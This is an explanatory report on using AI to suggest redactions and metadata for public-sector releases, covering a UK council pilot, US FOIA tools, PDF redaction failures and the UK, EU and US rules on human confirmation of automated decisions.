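# Human confirmation, auto-approval and active learning in AI-assisted public-sector document processing

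## The work of releasing public documents, and who decides when software helps

Public bodies release many documents, such as planning applications that councils put online and records that government departments disclose under freedom-of-information laws. Before a document is released, someone must redact it, which means permanently removing details that the law protects, such as private phone numbers. Someone must also record its metadata, which are facts about the document such as its title, date and type, so that people can file it and find it again.

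Both jobs are slow and consist mostly of reading, so public bodies have started to use AI for part of them. The software suggests what to black out and what to record. A public employee, referred to here as the officer, reviews the suggestions and is responsible for the result. The practical dispute is over how much of that review the officer can skip.

### One planning application

Suppose a woman applies to her council for permission to turn a barn into a house. She submits a set of drawings and a form with her signature, her phone number and two addresses, because the barn is a few miles from her home. Planning law in England requires the council to keep a register of applications that anyone can inspect, so that neighbours can find out about proposals and object to them. Data protection law also requires the council to protect her personal details. Councils differ in what they remove.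 In this example, the council removes her home address, signature and phone number but keeps the barn's address, because the register entry would be useless without it.

The same conflict arises when an authority releases a document on request. In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives an authority 20 working days to answer, and whatever it sends must still comply with data protection law. Chen (2025) reports in *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities* that tribunals have accepted the work of redaction as a ground for refusing a request as too burdensome, in a Salford City Council case in 2012 and a Home Office case in 2019. Slow redaction may therefore prevent the public from getting a document at all.

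An authority can also redact too much and too little in the same release. Yildirim (2026), in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover*, recalls the US government's release of its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Representative Jamie Raskin complained of masses of needless redactions, and the release also exposed information about victims.

Software of the kind that four UK councils have piloted for planning files helps with redaction and with metadata. On the barn application its redaction suggestions might look like this (the numbers are invented):

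| Detail on the form | Should it go? | Did the software suggest it? | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Yes | Yes | 0.99 |
| Home address | Yes | Yes | 0.93 |
| Barn's address | No | Yes | 0.91 |
| Council's reference number | No | Yes | 0.60 |
| Signature | Yes | No | none |

Recall is the share of protected details that the software finds, here two out of three. Precision is the share of the software's suggestions that are right, here two out of four. The signature is a missed item, a protected detail that the software did not suggest redacting. Removing the barn's address from the published form would be over-redaction, which means withholding information that the public has a right to see.

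A recall of two-thirds is realistic. Chen cites one research system with a claimed recall of 98%, but also an evaluation by El-Hayek and colleagues of four open-source tools on Australian doctors' notes, where the best tool's recall was 67%. Chen criticises the more flattering figures because developers usually test on ready-made datasets, where someone has already decided what counts as sensitive. Making that decision is often the hard part of reviewing a real file.

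The confidence score is a model's numerical estimate of how likely a suggestion is to be right. It is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten suggestions with scores near 0.9 are right. The mistake over the barn's address, at 0.91, would not be a sign that the model is broken, because a well-calibrated model gets about one in eleven suggestions with that score wrong.

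Confirmation means the officer explicitly accepts, corrects or rejects a suggestion before it takes effect. On this form she would accept the phone number and the home address and reject the other two suggestions. Auto-approval means suggestions above a set confidence take effect without an officer seeing each one. The US State Department's declassification programme accepts confident predictions in this way. With a threshold of 0.9, the software would remove the phone number, the home address and the barn's address from the form, and the officer would review only the reference number.

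The signature gets through under either rule. It has no score, so no threshold can send it to the officer, and she will release it if she only checks the list of suggestions. She has to read the page to catch it. Whether she does depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself.

Metadata errors are easier to fix than missed redactions, because the council cannot retrieve a phone number that a stranger has already copied. The software might correctly read "proposed floor plan" off a drawing but record the scale as 1:50 when it is 1:100. That could mislead a neighbour who measures the drawing, but the council can correct the entry the next day.

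### Who is in charge

A council could use the same model for human confirmation or auto-approval. The two arrangements differ in who does the work, and Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that they need separate names.

In their human-in-the-loop systems, the AI is in control and people supply corrections. For example, a viewer can object to a video recommendation, and the software takes the objection into account but still picks the next video. In an AI-in-the-loop system, the person is in control and the software assists. Their example is a doctor who prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a painful knee. The software flags the diabetes, and the doctor may decide that the acute pain must come first or change the prescription. A useful test of which kind of system is in use is whether the person would be doing the work without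 the software, as the doctor would.

The design for handling the barn form is AI-in-the-loop if the officer reads the form and decides what to remove, using the software's marks as prompts. It is human-in-the-loop, in the narrow sense, if the software redacts the form and refers only exceptions or doubtful cases to her. Natarajan and colleagues also classify active learning as human-in-the-loop. In active learning, the system selects which cases a person should label next so that it learns the most from the labels.

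The paper draws two further contrasts, one of which concerns where bias enters. According to its summary, human-in-the-loop systems are mainly vulnerable to bias in the historical data and domain knowledge that went into the model, while AI-in-the-loop systems add the bias of the person who interprets the output. Elsewhere, however, the paper traces bias in human-in-the-loop systems partly to the human experts who advise them, so the distinction is less clear than the summary suggests. Bias in the data is a current problem for redaction. Chen cites work by Mansfield and colleagues, who found that tools for masking personal details make notably more errors on names associated with Black and Asian or Pacific Islander people. An officer who is in charge can correct such errors, but she can also approve them or add her own.

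The two kinds of system also differ in how they should be evaluated. Accuracy, precision and recall are the usual measures of a human-in-the-loop system. Natarajan and colleagues think these are insufficient where a person decides, because the person and the software must then be judged together, against the purpose of the work and considerations such as fairness that no score fully captures. They call ablation studies, which remove a component and observe the effect on the outcome, essential for such systems. For a council, that would mean comparing the finished documents of officers who have the software with those of officers who do not. This seems right, and it is a more demanding test than recall alone. A tool with 95% recall could still make the council's releases worse if officers used to catch 98% and have stopped reading the documents.

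A council system with a confirmation step can be of either kind. Natarajan and colleagues class fraud detection, where the AI flags transactions and people confirm them, as automation. By that example, an officer who only clicks through suggested redactions is part of an automated system, whatever her job description. They also think that one kind of system usually contains the other, with automation suited to the well-defined parts of a job and human decision to the rest. Redaction can be divided this way. A lawyer at the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told MuckRock, a US site that covers public-records requests, that software can be very efficient at finding all the phone numbers across a set of documents, but he did not think AI should decide redactions that depend on understanding the context. On the barn form, the phone number is easy to identify, but distinguishing the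 home address from the barn's requires some idea of what the form is for.

The terminology can mislead readers of policies and tenders. Natarajan and colleagues observe that much of the literature groups both kinds of system together, and Chen defines "human-in-the-loop" as a hybrid of human oversight and automation, which would cover either. Chen insists that AI must not replace human judgement in redaction, but recommends a workflow close to auto-approval, in which documents that the AI finds sufficiently clear proceed with minimal intervention. When officials promise a human in the loop in a policy or tender, readers still need to find out whether anyone looks at the suggestions the software is confident about and at the pages where it suggested nothing.

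### How far public bodies use these tools

The best count of British public authorities using AI to redact documents comes from a small survey that is already old. In October 2024 Chen sent freedom-of-information requests to 44 authorities: ten NHS trusts, ten government bodies and the 24 Russell Group universities. The requests asked how each authority redacts documents, whether it uses AI, who reviews the output and how it trains its staff. Of the 30 that replied, only one was using AI, and it said it was still implementing its tool, Smartbox.ai. The tool makes a first pass for personal information, then a team member reviews the document and the proposed redactions.

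The one-in-thirty figure is not a reliable national rate. The sample included no councils, so the figure does not directly apply to planning departments, and only four of the ten government bodies answered. Freedom-of-information requests also reach only recorded information, and Chen dropped authorities that kept refusing on grounds of cost. The more durable finding may be that half of those who replied held no information on a redaction policy or procedure, and only six reported any training. An authority without a written standard will struggle to check whether software is redacting correctly.

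American agencies have gone further. Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), federal agencies must disclose records on request unless an exemption applies. Early tools were limited. *Some U.S. Government Agencies Are Testing out AI*, from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes a MITRE prototype that located records and suggested redactions under at least three of the law's nine exemptions, but left the decisions to people. In September 2026 the Washington Post reported a much broader push, also covered by Yildirim and by Dent (2026) in *The US Government Plans To Use AI To Help Redact Documents*. According to Yildirim, Customs and Border Protection is acquiring a Google tool, the Interior Department uses Microsoft's, the Justice Department uses tools from the company Veritone, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is developing its own. Employees still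 review whatever the AI recommends.

FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing* reports, however, that Customs and Border Protection also uses RelativityOne. The software adjusts to reviewers' decisions and can then, according to a departmental privacy analysis, "independently" tag documents as relevant or irrelevant. It is unclear how often the agency lets it do so, but a wrongly tagged document may never reach the redactor or the requester. The parent department, Homeland Security, lists its planned redaction tool as "not high-impact", which exempts it from some risk-management requirements. There is also no central guidance on AI in FOIA work. Adam Marshall notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that an advisory subcommittee asked the Justice Department for such guidance in 2024, and that the department had issued none by the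 end of September 2026.

HHS announced its pilot on 24 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *HHS Launches Searchable Records Portal, Tests AI for FOIA Reviews*. The system searches for records, spots duplicates, helps judge relevance and proposes redactions. The department calls it "SI", for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. HHS states in a fact sheet, *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*, that human analysts review and approve every suggestion. It reports one run of 13,089 pages in just over eight hours, with 148,813 redactions, and an error rate below 5% on the records submitted for review.

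These are the department's own figures, and HHS does not define an error. It reports that no name, personal address or identifying number remained in the pages that people reviewed by hand. This is a claim about recall, but HHS does not say how many pages they reviewed or how those pages were chosen. A random audit, meaning a full independent check of documents drawn at random, would be much better evidence. The fact sheet gives no separate figure for over-redaction, which is the failure that critics expect. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told FedScoop that agencies already redact too much and that AI trained on their past responses will do the same.

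### Requests, backlogs and staff

Agencies are buying these tools because they are overwhelmed by requests. According to Marshall, US federal agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal 2025, a million more than a decade earlier. The Department of Homeland Security alone received over a million.

Meanwhile, the people who answer requests have been leaving. The Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), the federal FOIA ombudsman, compared 25 large agencies across two years in its *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Backlog here means requests past their legal deadline at the end of the year, and the last column is calculated by simple division.

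| Agency | Full-time FOIA staff, 2024 → 2025 | Backlog, 2024 → 2025 | Backlog per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 agencies | 5,085 → 4,272 | 255,890 → 324,543 | 50 → 76 |
| Homeland Security | 787 → 548 | 141,420 → 168,505 | 180 → 307 |
| HHS | 406 → 333 | 12,685 → 18,360 | 31 → 55 |
| State | 264 → 195 | 21,615 → 27,619 | 82 → 142 |
| Education | 110 → 51 | 2,485 → 4,570 | 23 → 90 |

Staffing does not fully explain changes in FOIA backlogs. The Treasury lost 39% of its FOIA staff and its backlog barely changed. But the Small Business Administration expanded its staff by half and cut its backlog by almost three-quarters, which suggests that hiring, and not only software, can reduce backlogs.

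British figures are patchier. Chen gives 70,475 requests for 2023, up 34% on the year before, from a government bulletin that covers central bodies but not councils. Practitioners told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information in most of the UK, that people now draft requests with AI and that the results can be long, repetitive and wide in scope. In *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the ICO says this may explain the rise that many authorities saw in 2025, though it gives no totals.

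A shortage of staff is a reason to buy the software, but it is also a concern because staff must confirm the software's redactions. The HHS run produced more than eleven redactions a page. At five seconds each, one analyst would need about 207 hours, or just over five working weeks, to confirm them all. This doesn't include the time needed to read the pages for anything the software missed.

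## A planning-document system, from upload to publication

Malmqvist and Barber (2026), in *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning*, describe the software that the four UK councils have piloted, labelled Howard in their architecture diagram, and report some early tests. Howard runs inside the planning software of Arcus Global, the Cambridge company Barber works for, so this is a supplier's account, although Malmqvist and Barber are fairly candid about where their numbers come from.

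The project began with a proof of concept from April to July 2025 to test whether current AI models could read planning documents well enough. The council pilot started that autumn. The four councils are a mostly rural authority with about 6,000 applications a year, a fast-growing urban one with 4,500, a London borough with 5,000 and a smaller industrial and residential one with 2,000.

### From upload to suggestion

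Suppose the applicant with the barn uploads her form as a PDF. Howard first turns each page into an image, because it relies on a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. It then uses older image-processing techniques to narrow the search to the relevant regions, such as the part of a drawing where the scale usually appears. Finally, Howard fills in a prompt template with detailed instructions on what to look for, and sends the prompt and the images to a commercial model from a provider such as Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

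The request travels over a private network connection, but the model has to receive the applicant's phone number and signature to find them. An outside company's model therefore processes her details before the council has redacted anything.

Howard then checks the reply against a schema, a fixed description of the fields and formats a valid answer must have. If the call fails or the reply breaks the schema, Howard can try again with a more explicit prompt. Rules filter out probable false positives, and a further step puts the values into a standard format, so that the same date written in two ways ends up alike. An audit log that nobody can edit afterwards records every step, including retries.

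These checks catch malformed answers better than wrong ones. A scale of 1:50 has a valid form even if the drawing is marked 1:100. The filters can also introduce errors, because a rule that discards a real phone number as a false positive creates a missed item before the officer has seen anything. Malmqvist and Barber do not list the rules or report how often they discard something real.

### What the officer does with the suggestions

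Howard has three workflows, and the officer's job is different in each.

Howard fills in metadata fields such as title, date and scale beside a view of the document. The officer compares them with the document, corrects any mistakes and saves the record, which confirms all the fields at once.

Howard lists the personal details it finds, showing each one's type, such as a name or an email address, its value and a confidence score. It redacts an item only after the officer confirms it. The score comes from the vision-language model itself, and Malmqvist and Barber report no test of whether it is well calibrated. For details with a regular structure, such as emails, phone numbers and postcodes, the software also checks the format before the change takes effect.

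These two screens have opposite defaults. An officer who saves a record without checking it accepts every metadata suggestion, but one who ignores the list of personal details publishes the form unredacted. The list includes only the details the model found, and Malmqvist and Barber describe no step in which the officer searches the page for others. She can see the document, though, and could presumably redact by hand.

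The third workflow is for site plans. The officer uses a menu to choose which features to look for, such as a north arrow or a scale bar, and Howard draws a box around each one it detects. The boxes help her judge whether the plan is valid.

Malmqvist and Barber give one example of a rule in full. Councils commonly require a site location plan to show a north arrow and an acceptable scale, such as 1:1250 or 1:2500. The model proposes regions that might contain the arrow and the scale bar, and the software reads the text where it expects to find the scale. An ordinary fixed rule then makes two checks:

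1. The model has detected at least one north arrow with sufficient confidence.
2. The scale text matches a pattern that the authority has set in advance.

Howard shows the findings on the plan for the officer to confirm or override. This arrangement separates the uncertain part, spotting an arrow on a cluttered drawing, from the rule, which anyone can read, so an officer can tell an applicant exactly why the plan failed. But the rule checks only that the plan states an acceptable scale, so a plan with the right label on a drawing of the wrong size would pass.

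### Removing the text from the file

Once the officer has confirmed the phone number and home address, the system has to remove them from the PDF. This is easy to get wrong, because a page can look redacted while the file still contains them.

Many PDFs store text as instructions about which characters to draw and where. Drawing a black rectangle over a phone number adds another instruction but leaves the number in the file, where a reader can still select, copy and paste it. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, tested 11 popular redaction tools and found that two, PDFescape Online and the ordinary mode of PDFzorro, left the text under the box. They also searched a public archive of more than 10 million US court documents and found 710 with recoverable text under the boxes. That text included about 6,500 names and, in many cases, entire paragraphs.

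Some of the Epstein files that the US Justice Department released in December 2025 had the same fault. The Washington Times (2025) printed a recovered line from a civil case, an allegation about payments to witnesses. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* confirmed that the hidden text could be copied and pasted, and inferred that officials had drawn black boxes instead of using the redaction tool in Adobe Acrobat.

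True content removal means deleting the protected material from every place in the file where it is stored. A scanned form may store it in two places, because scanning software often adds an invisible layer of searchable text over the picture. If the phone number is removed from only one of them, people can still see it in the picture or find it by searching the text. A PDF may also contain the author's name or traces of earlier revisions, which are not removed by drawing boxes on the page.

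In Howard's case, the software marks the confirmed items on an editing layer. A PDF editor from the councils' software supplier then merges this layer into the page and removes the content underneath. A final scrub checks that no recoverable text remains at the redacted spots. The audit log links the suggestions, the officer's choices, the coordinates of each redaction and a hash of the finished file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). If a phone number later turns up online, the council can check whether the software had suggested removing it and whether the officer had agreed.

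This design is sound in principle. The editor is apparently the one described in *Arcus PDF Edit* (2026), a service description for public-sector buyers. Arcus Global promises that it permanently removes text and images, but Bland and colleagues did not test it. According to the description, the editor can also save the result as a new file on the same record. The unredacted original then remains beside it, so the council must take care to publish the right one. The scrub, as Malmqvist and Barber describe it, checks only the redacted spots, so it would miss an applicant's name in the file's hidden properties.

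#### What the gap can reveal

Even proper removal can leave clues, because most tools keep the rest of the line where it was, leaving a gap as wide as the missing word. In Times New Roman, "martian", "templar" and "mineral" are equally wide, but "cat" could not fill the same gap. An attacker can try each name on a list and discard those that don't fit. Bland and colleagues wrote a program that rejects about 80,000 guesses a second on an old laptop.

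Microsoft Word makes the problem worse. When it saves a document as a PDF, it shifts characters by tiny amounts to correct rounding errors that build up from left to right, so the positions of the characters after a redacted name can depend on the name. In simulations with a surname in 10-point Calibri, an attacker who knew how common each surname was would guess correctly about 80% of the time.

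The attack was much less effective on real files. Bland and colleagues tried it on 769 vulnerable name redactions in US government documents and narrowed only three to a single candidate. In the freedom-of-information files, the median redaction still had 494 possible names. The danger is greater when the attacker starts with a short list, as a developer would when trying to find out which of a dozen neighbours wrote an objection. Phone numbers are safe from this attack because digits are nearly all the same width.

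All the defences have drawbacks. The US National Security Agency, according to Bland and colleagues, advises replacing the sensitive words in the original Word file before making the PDF, but a council usually has only the PDF the applicant sent. Converting the page to an image blurs the measurements. In a small test, this cut the number of distinguishable widths from about 2,000 to about 250, though Bland and colleagues warn that real images may leak more. Conversion also makes the text unsearchable unless the council runs text recognition again afterwards. Blacking out the whole line is safer than this, but it withholds words the public is entitled to read. For most planning forms, I expect an unredacted signature to matter more than any of this.

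### How the software did in tests

Malmqvist and Barber tested the proof of concept on 440 planning documents from two authorities. Planners had already processed these documents for publication, so their earlier decisions served as the right answers. The researchers compared the proof of concept with older methods: a statistical text-labelling model, word lists, fixed patterns for emails and phone numbers, and template matching for symbols on drawings.

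Besides recall, the table uses F1 and mean average precision, which both run from 0 to 1. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high. The table uses mean average precision for symbols on plans, and counts a detection as correct if the overlap between the software's box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

| What the software looked for | Measure | Older methods | Howard |
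|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Recall | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Addresses | Recall | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Emails | Recall | not reported | 0.99 |
| Phone numbers | Recall | not reported | 0.98 |
| Signatures | Recall | not reported | 0.92 |
| Document title | F1 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Document date | F1 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| North arrow | Mean average precision | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Red line around the site | Mean average precision | 0.42 | 0.71 |

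The newer model missed 3% of names, compared with 10% for the older methods, and 6% of addresses, compared with 15%. There is no comparison for emails and phone numbers, though one would be useful, because fixed patterns ought to do well on these and a council might not need the newer model for them.

Even with high recall for each kind of detail, Howard would miss something on many forms. Take a form with one name, one address, one email, one phone number and one signature to remove. If misses are independent, the chance that Howard finds all five is 0.97 × 0.94 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.92, or about 81%. Nearly one form in five would then contain a missed detail that only someone reading the page could catch. The four pilot councils together handle about 17,500 applications a year, so with one such form per application, roughly 3,300 forms a year would have a missed detail. In practice, misses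 probably cluster on bad scans, so fewer forms would be affected.

The recall figures also depend on the planners' redaction decisions, which the test treated as correct. Generally, a single planner had made each decision. If that planner overlooked a phone number, the test treated it as not needing redaction, so missing it did not lower the software's recall. The figures therefore measure agreement with individual planners' past work, which may be better or worse than the law requires.

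Malmqvist and Barber do not say how many of the 440 documents were in the test set. This matters most for the rarer details. If the set had 50 signatures, a recall of 0.92 would mean four misses, and the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.81 to 0.97. The paper also gives no precision figure for personal details. A tool that flagged every name on every page, including the architect's, would have excellent recall, but the officer would have to reject many wrong suggestions to avoid over-redacting.

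### Time, cost and the missing comparison

The median time per document was 35 seconds with the software, compared with a baseline of 65 seconds. Users accepted 92% of suggestions, which could mean that the suggestions were good or that people accepted them without checking. They gave the software 78.5 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire about ease of use.

All these numbers come from the proof of concept, which ran in a controlled setting, not in the councils' live work. The developers replaced its simple demonstration screen for the pilot, so the timings may not carry over to the screen officers now use. Malmqvist and Barber do not report how many people took part or exactly what work the 65 seconds covered.

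The most important missing measurement is how many protected details officers catch, with and without the software. Without it, the 30 seconds saved are hard to interpret. If officers used to spend that time typing titles and drawing boxes, the saving is a clear gain, but if they spent it reading the page, they now work faster and miss more signatures. The with-and-without comparison that Natarajan and colleagues call for would show which is true.

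Malmqvist and Barber put the cost of running the model at about $0.046 a document, almost all of it for input text and images and output text. Other providers' models cost between $0.042 and $0.052, and a document that needs a second pass by a stronger model costs about $0.071. At 30 seconds saved per document, the council pays roughly $5.50 in model fees for each hour of officer time saved. That figure excludes software licences, integration and the cost of any leak. These low fees suggest that cost is a poor reason to limit automated checking, since running a second model over every page would add only a few cents a document.

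The developers gave the councils an online calculator to help make the business case. A council enters its number of applications, the number of documents in each and the hourly cost of an officer, and the calculator estimates the hours saved and the payback period. Malmqvist and Barber say that the calculator was instrumental in winning managers' support, and that it was meant to structure the discussion rather than make firm predictions. The pilot is meant to test its estimates.

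No results from the pilot appear to have been published by early December 2026. Reports on two other planning tools don't show whether an officer with redaction software misses fewer phone numbers, because those tools do different work. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) reports that PlanAssist, a tool for routine planning checks that Google DeepMind developed with the UK government, cut assessment times for householder applications by up to 58%. The tool in the Local Government Association's *Milton Keynes City Council and Valon* validates applications and summarises public comments.

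### Learning from officers without approving itself

Malmqvist and Barber say that Howard should improve over time by learning from officers' decisions, and they present active learning as an alternative to auto-approval. Their one-sentence explanation of how this works in the pilot is that "uncertain cases identified by the model are prioritized for additional human review" and that "the system does not learn to self-approve".

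The second half is a clear commitment that Howard will not start redacting phone numbers without confirmation, however often officers agree with its suggestions. Low-confidence suggestions can get more attention, but officers must still confirm high-confidence ones.

Malmqvist and Barber are much vaguer about the first half and give no algorithm for it. They do not define an uncertain case or say whether Howard uses the confidence scores on the officer's screen to find one. An officer already has to confirm every redaction, so it is also unclear what additional review means. It might be a second officer, a warning beside the item or a place at the top of the list. Malmqvist and Barber also do not explain what happens to an officer's correction, or whether it changes the prompts, the filtering rules or the model.

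## What the law asks of the person who confirms

Howard waits for an officer's confirmation because its developers designed it to. None of the main UK, EU or US rules on AI expressly requires a person to confirm each suggested redaction. The duties depend on whether the software is making a decision about someone and how much harm that decision could do, so they may differ for a phone number, a drawing's scale and a paragraph withheld from a journalist.

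### Is a redaction a decision about a person?

The UK GDPR, the version of the EU's data protection regulation that Britain kept after Brexit, has special rules for automated decisions. Parliament rewrote them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the Act's *Commencement No. 6* regulations (2026) brought the new rules into force on 5 February 2026.

The new rules are Articles 22A to 22D, in the chapter called *Rights of the data subject*. They apply if three things are true:

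1. A system makes a decision about a person.
2. The decision has a legal effect on that person or a "similarly significant" one.
3. There is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

Draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), defines "decision" broadly as a conclusion, reached after some analysis, that may influence what happens or engage someone's rights. Under the guidance, software does not make a decision if it only applies a rule that a person has set. The ICO's example is a shop that chooses which payment cards to accept and uses a machine to reject the others.

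On the barn application, the scale of a drawing is not about a person. Removing everything that looks like a phone number is similar to the payment-card example. Distinguishing the applicant's home address from the barn's takes more analysis, so it might count as a decision. The ICO's examples are evidence against this, though, because they involve judging a person, such as assessing the risk a tenant poses, whereas a redaction tool identifies what words on a page refer to.

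It is also hard to judge whether a decision's effect is significant. A published phone number means a few unwanted calls for most applicants, but a published home address could endanger someone hiding from a violent former partner. The ICO tells organisations to apply the safeguards to all their decisions unless they are confident that they can identify the people who would be seriously affected. A council can rarely tell from a planning form who is in hiding. So if software alone determines which addresses stay on the form, and if that counts as a decision, the council should probably treat it as significant.

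A person who makes a freedom-of-information request has a legal right to the information, so withholding a paragraph affects her legal position. But the authority usually withholds it because of someone else's personal data, or for a reason that has nothing to do with personal data. Article 22C applies only if the decision rests at least partly on personal data, and it does not specify whose. The requester could therefore argue that the rules protect her when software withholds a witness's name, but the point is unsettled.

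Howard's site-plan check would be a clearer case if it ran without an officer's involvement. A council that let the software reject applications because they lacked a north arrow would be refusing to consider them, and the ICO lists refusing a permit among decisions with a legal effect.

#### What counts as meaningful involvement

Under the draft guidance, the reviewer must assess every decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the outcome. The ICO states that ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. It also tells organisations to record what the reviewer did.

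Designing a system does not count as human involvement in its individual decisions, so a council that sets an auto-approval threshold of 0.9 has not put a human into each decision above it. A random audit can show roughly how often the software errs, but it does not turn the unaudited redactions into human decisions. Active learning does not do so either. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London Councils, which represents the capital's boroughs, advises that an officer who gives feedback to a model during training does not directly trigger the automated-decision rules. An officer who labels the 50 cases that the model found hardest is doing this kind of training work, and takes no part in the decisions on the other documents.

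Confirmation can also fail the test when an officer looks only at the list of suggestions. On the barn form, that officer has not considered the signature that the software missed, which is part of the relevant data. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

#### What happens if nobody is involved

Since February 2026, a British authority can usually let software make even a significant decision alone. The ICO describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). The authority must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations, give them access to human intervention and let them contest the result. Public bodies used to have an incentive to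 involve a person in the process, Shoosmiths points out, because doing so kept them outside the prohibition, but for most data that incentive has gone.

The new law's safeguards work much better for over-redaction than for leaks, which are the hardest mistakes to undo. A requester who gets a page with a paragraph blacked out can ask a person to review the redaction, and may have the paragraph a week later. An applicant whose home address has already been online for a week gains little from a right to contest its publication.

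Stricter rules remain for special category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity, religion and political opinions. Software may not take a significant decision alone if the decision rests even partly on such data, unless the person has given explicit consent or the decision meets narrow conditions that require both a substantial public interest and either a contract or legal authority. Planning files can contain such data. For example, a family may explain that it needs an extension for a disabled child, and the software has to process the child's diagnosis to suggest removing it. A council that auto-approves such redactions should work out in advance which condition it would rely on.

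Guidance for central government is also more cautious than the statute. The AI Playbook, a voluntary guide, tells civil servants to prevent generative AI from automatically taking destructive or irreversible actions, such as sending emails or modifying records. As Shoosmiths quotes it, "a human must be present to review the action". Publishing a redacted file is irreversible in practice, so this is about as close as British guidance gets to requiring confirmation. Read literally, "modifying records" would also cover changes to metadata.

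The details may change. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* reported that final guidance would follow in the summer. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. Ministers can also make regulations on whether a particular kind of human involvement is meaningful.

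### The stricter European rule

Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. EU authorities may therefore make such decisions only under the exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this rule broadly in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the agency could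 claim to have decided nothing while the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

A redaction supplier could argue, as SCHUFA did, that its software only suggests redactions. After this judgment, an officer's confirming click would not necessarily establish that the officer made the decision.

Courts may consider the working arrangements around a person's confirmation. Shoosmiths describes an Austrian case in which the court counted several controls as evidence that the process was not solely automated, including training advisers to make their own assessments, routinely scrutinising results, keeping records and discussing outcomes with the people concerned. UK courts are not bound by such rulings but still take account of them.

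Recent enforcement concerns effects much more serious than those of a typical redaction. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* reports a fine on a company whose system cut people off from earning money through its online platform when it detected suspected fraud or low ratings. No human assessed the cases. The fine is open to appeal. According to the article, routinely approving a system's recommendation is unlikely to count as meaningful intervention. That would apply equally to a public body with a confirm button.

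### Is the tool high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems as products. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems. Annex III defines most of these by their use, in fields such as education, employment, public benefits, policing, border control and the courts. Releasing documents is not on that list, so a tool like Howard would not normally be high-risk when a council uses it on planning files. A redaction tool might be high-risk if an authority uses it within one of the listed fields, for example on asylum files.

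Even then, Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must do at least one of four things:

- carry out a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing the human assessment
- prepare for an assessment that falls under Annex III

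The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Examples of narrow procedural tasks in Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, include structuring unstructured data and sorting incoming documents into categories. The recital classes indexing and searching files as preparatory tasks.

Metadata extraction fits these examples almost exactly. Removing phone numbers is probably a narrow procedural task as well. Redactions that need judgement are harder to classify. A suggested redaction that an officer will accept or reject looks preparatory, but one that software applies on its own does not prepare for anyone's assessment. If the redacted passage contained the evidence an asylum seeker needed to challenge a refusal, the redaction could influence the outcome. A tool could therefore lose its exemption through auto-approval where confirmation would have preserved it. Shoosmiths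 likewise treats the existence and timing of human input as important to the classification.

If the tool were high-risk, Article 14 would require its supplier to design it for effective human oversight, so that a reviewer could understand and monitor it, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it. Howard's officers can already reject any suggestion, but they cannot correctly interpret a confidence score of 0.93 if nobody has tested the model's calibration. The Act requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, where two competent people must separately check a match.

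The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. Shoosmiths does not expect the Act to affect UK councils directly, but it expects suppliers to build human review into products they also sell in Britain.

### What US agencies must do

The main US rule on federal agencies' use of AI is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It classes AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency must test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a route of appeal.

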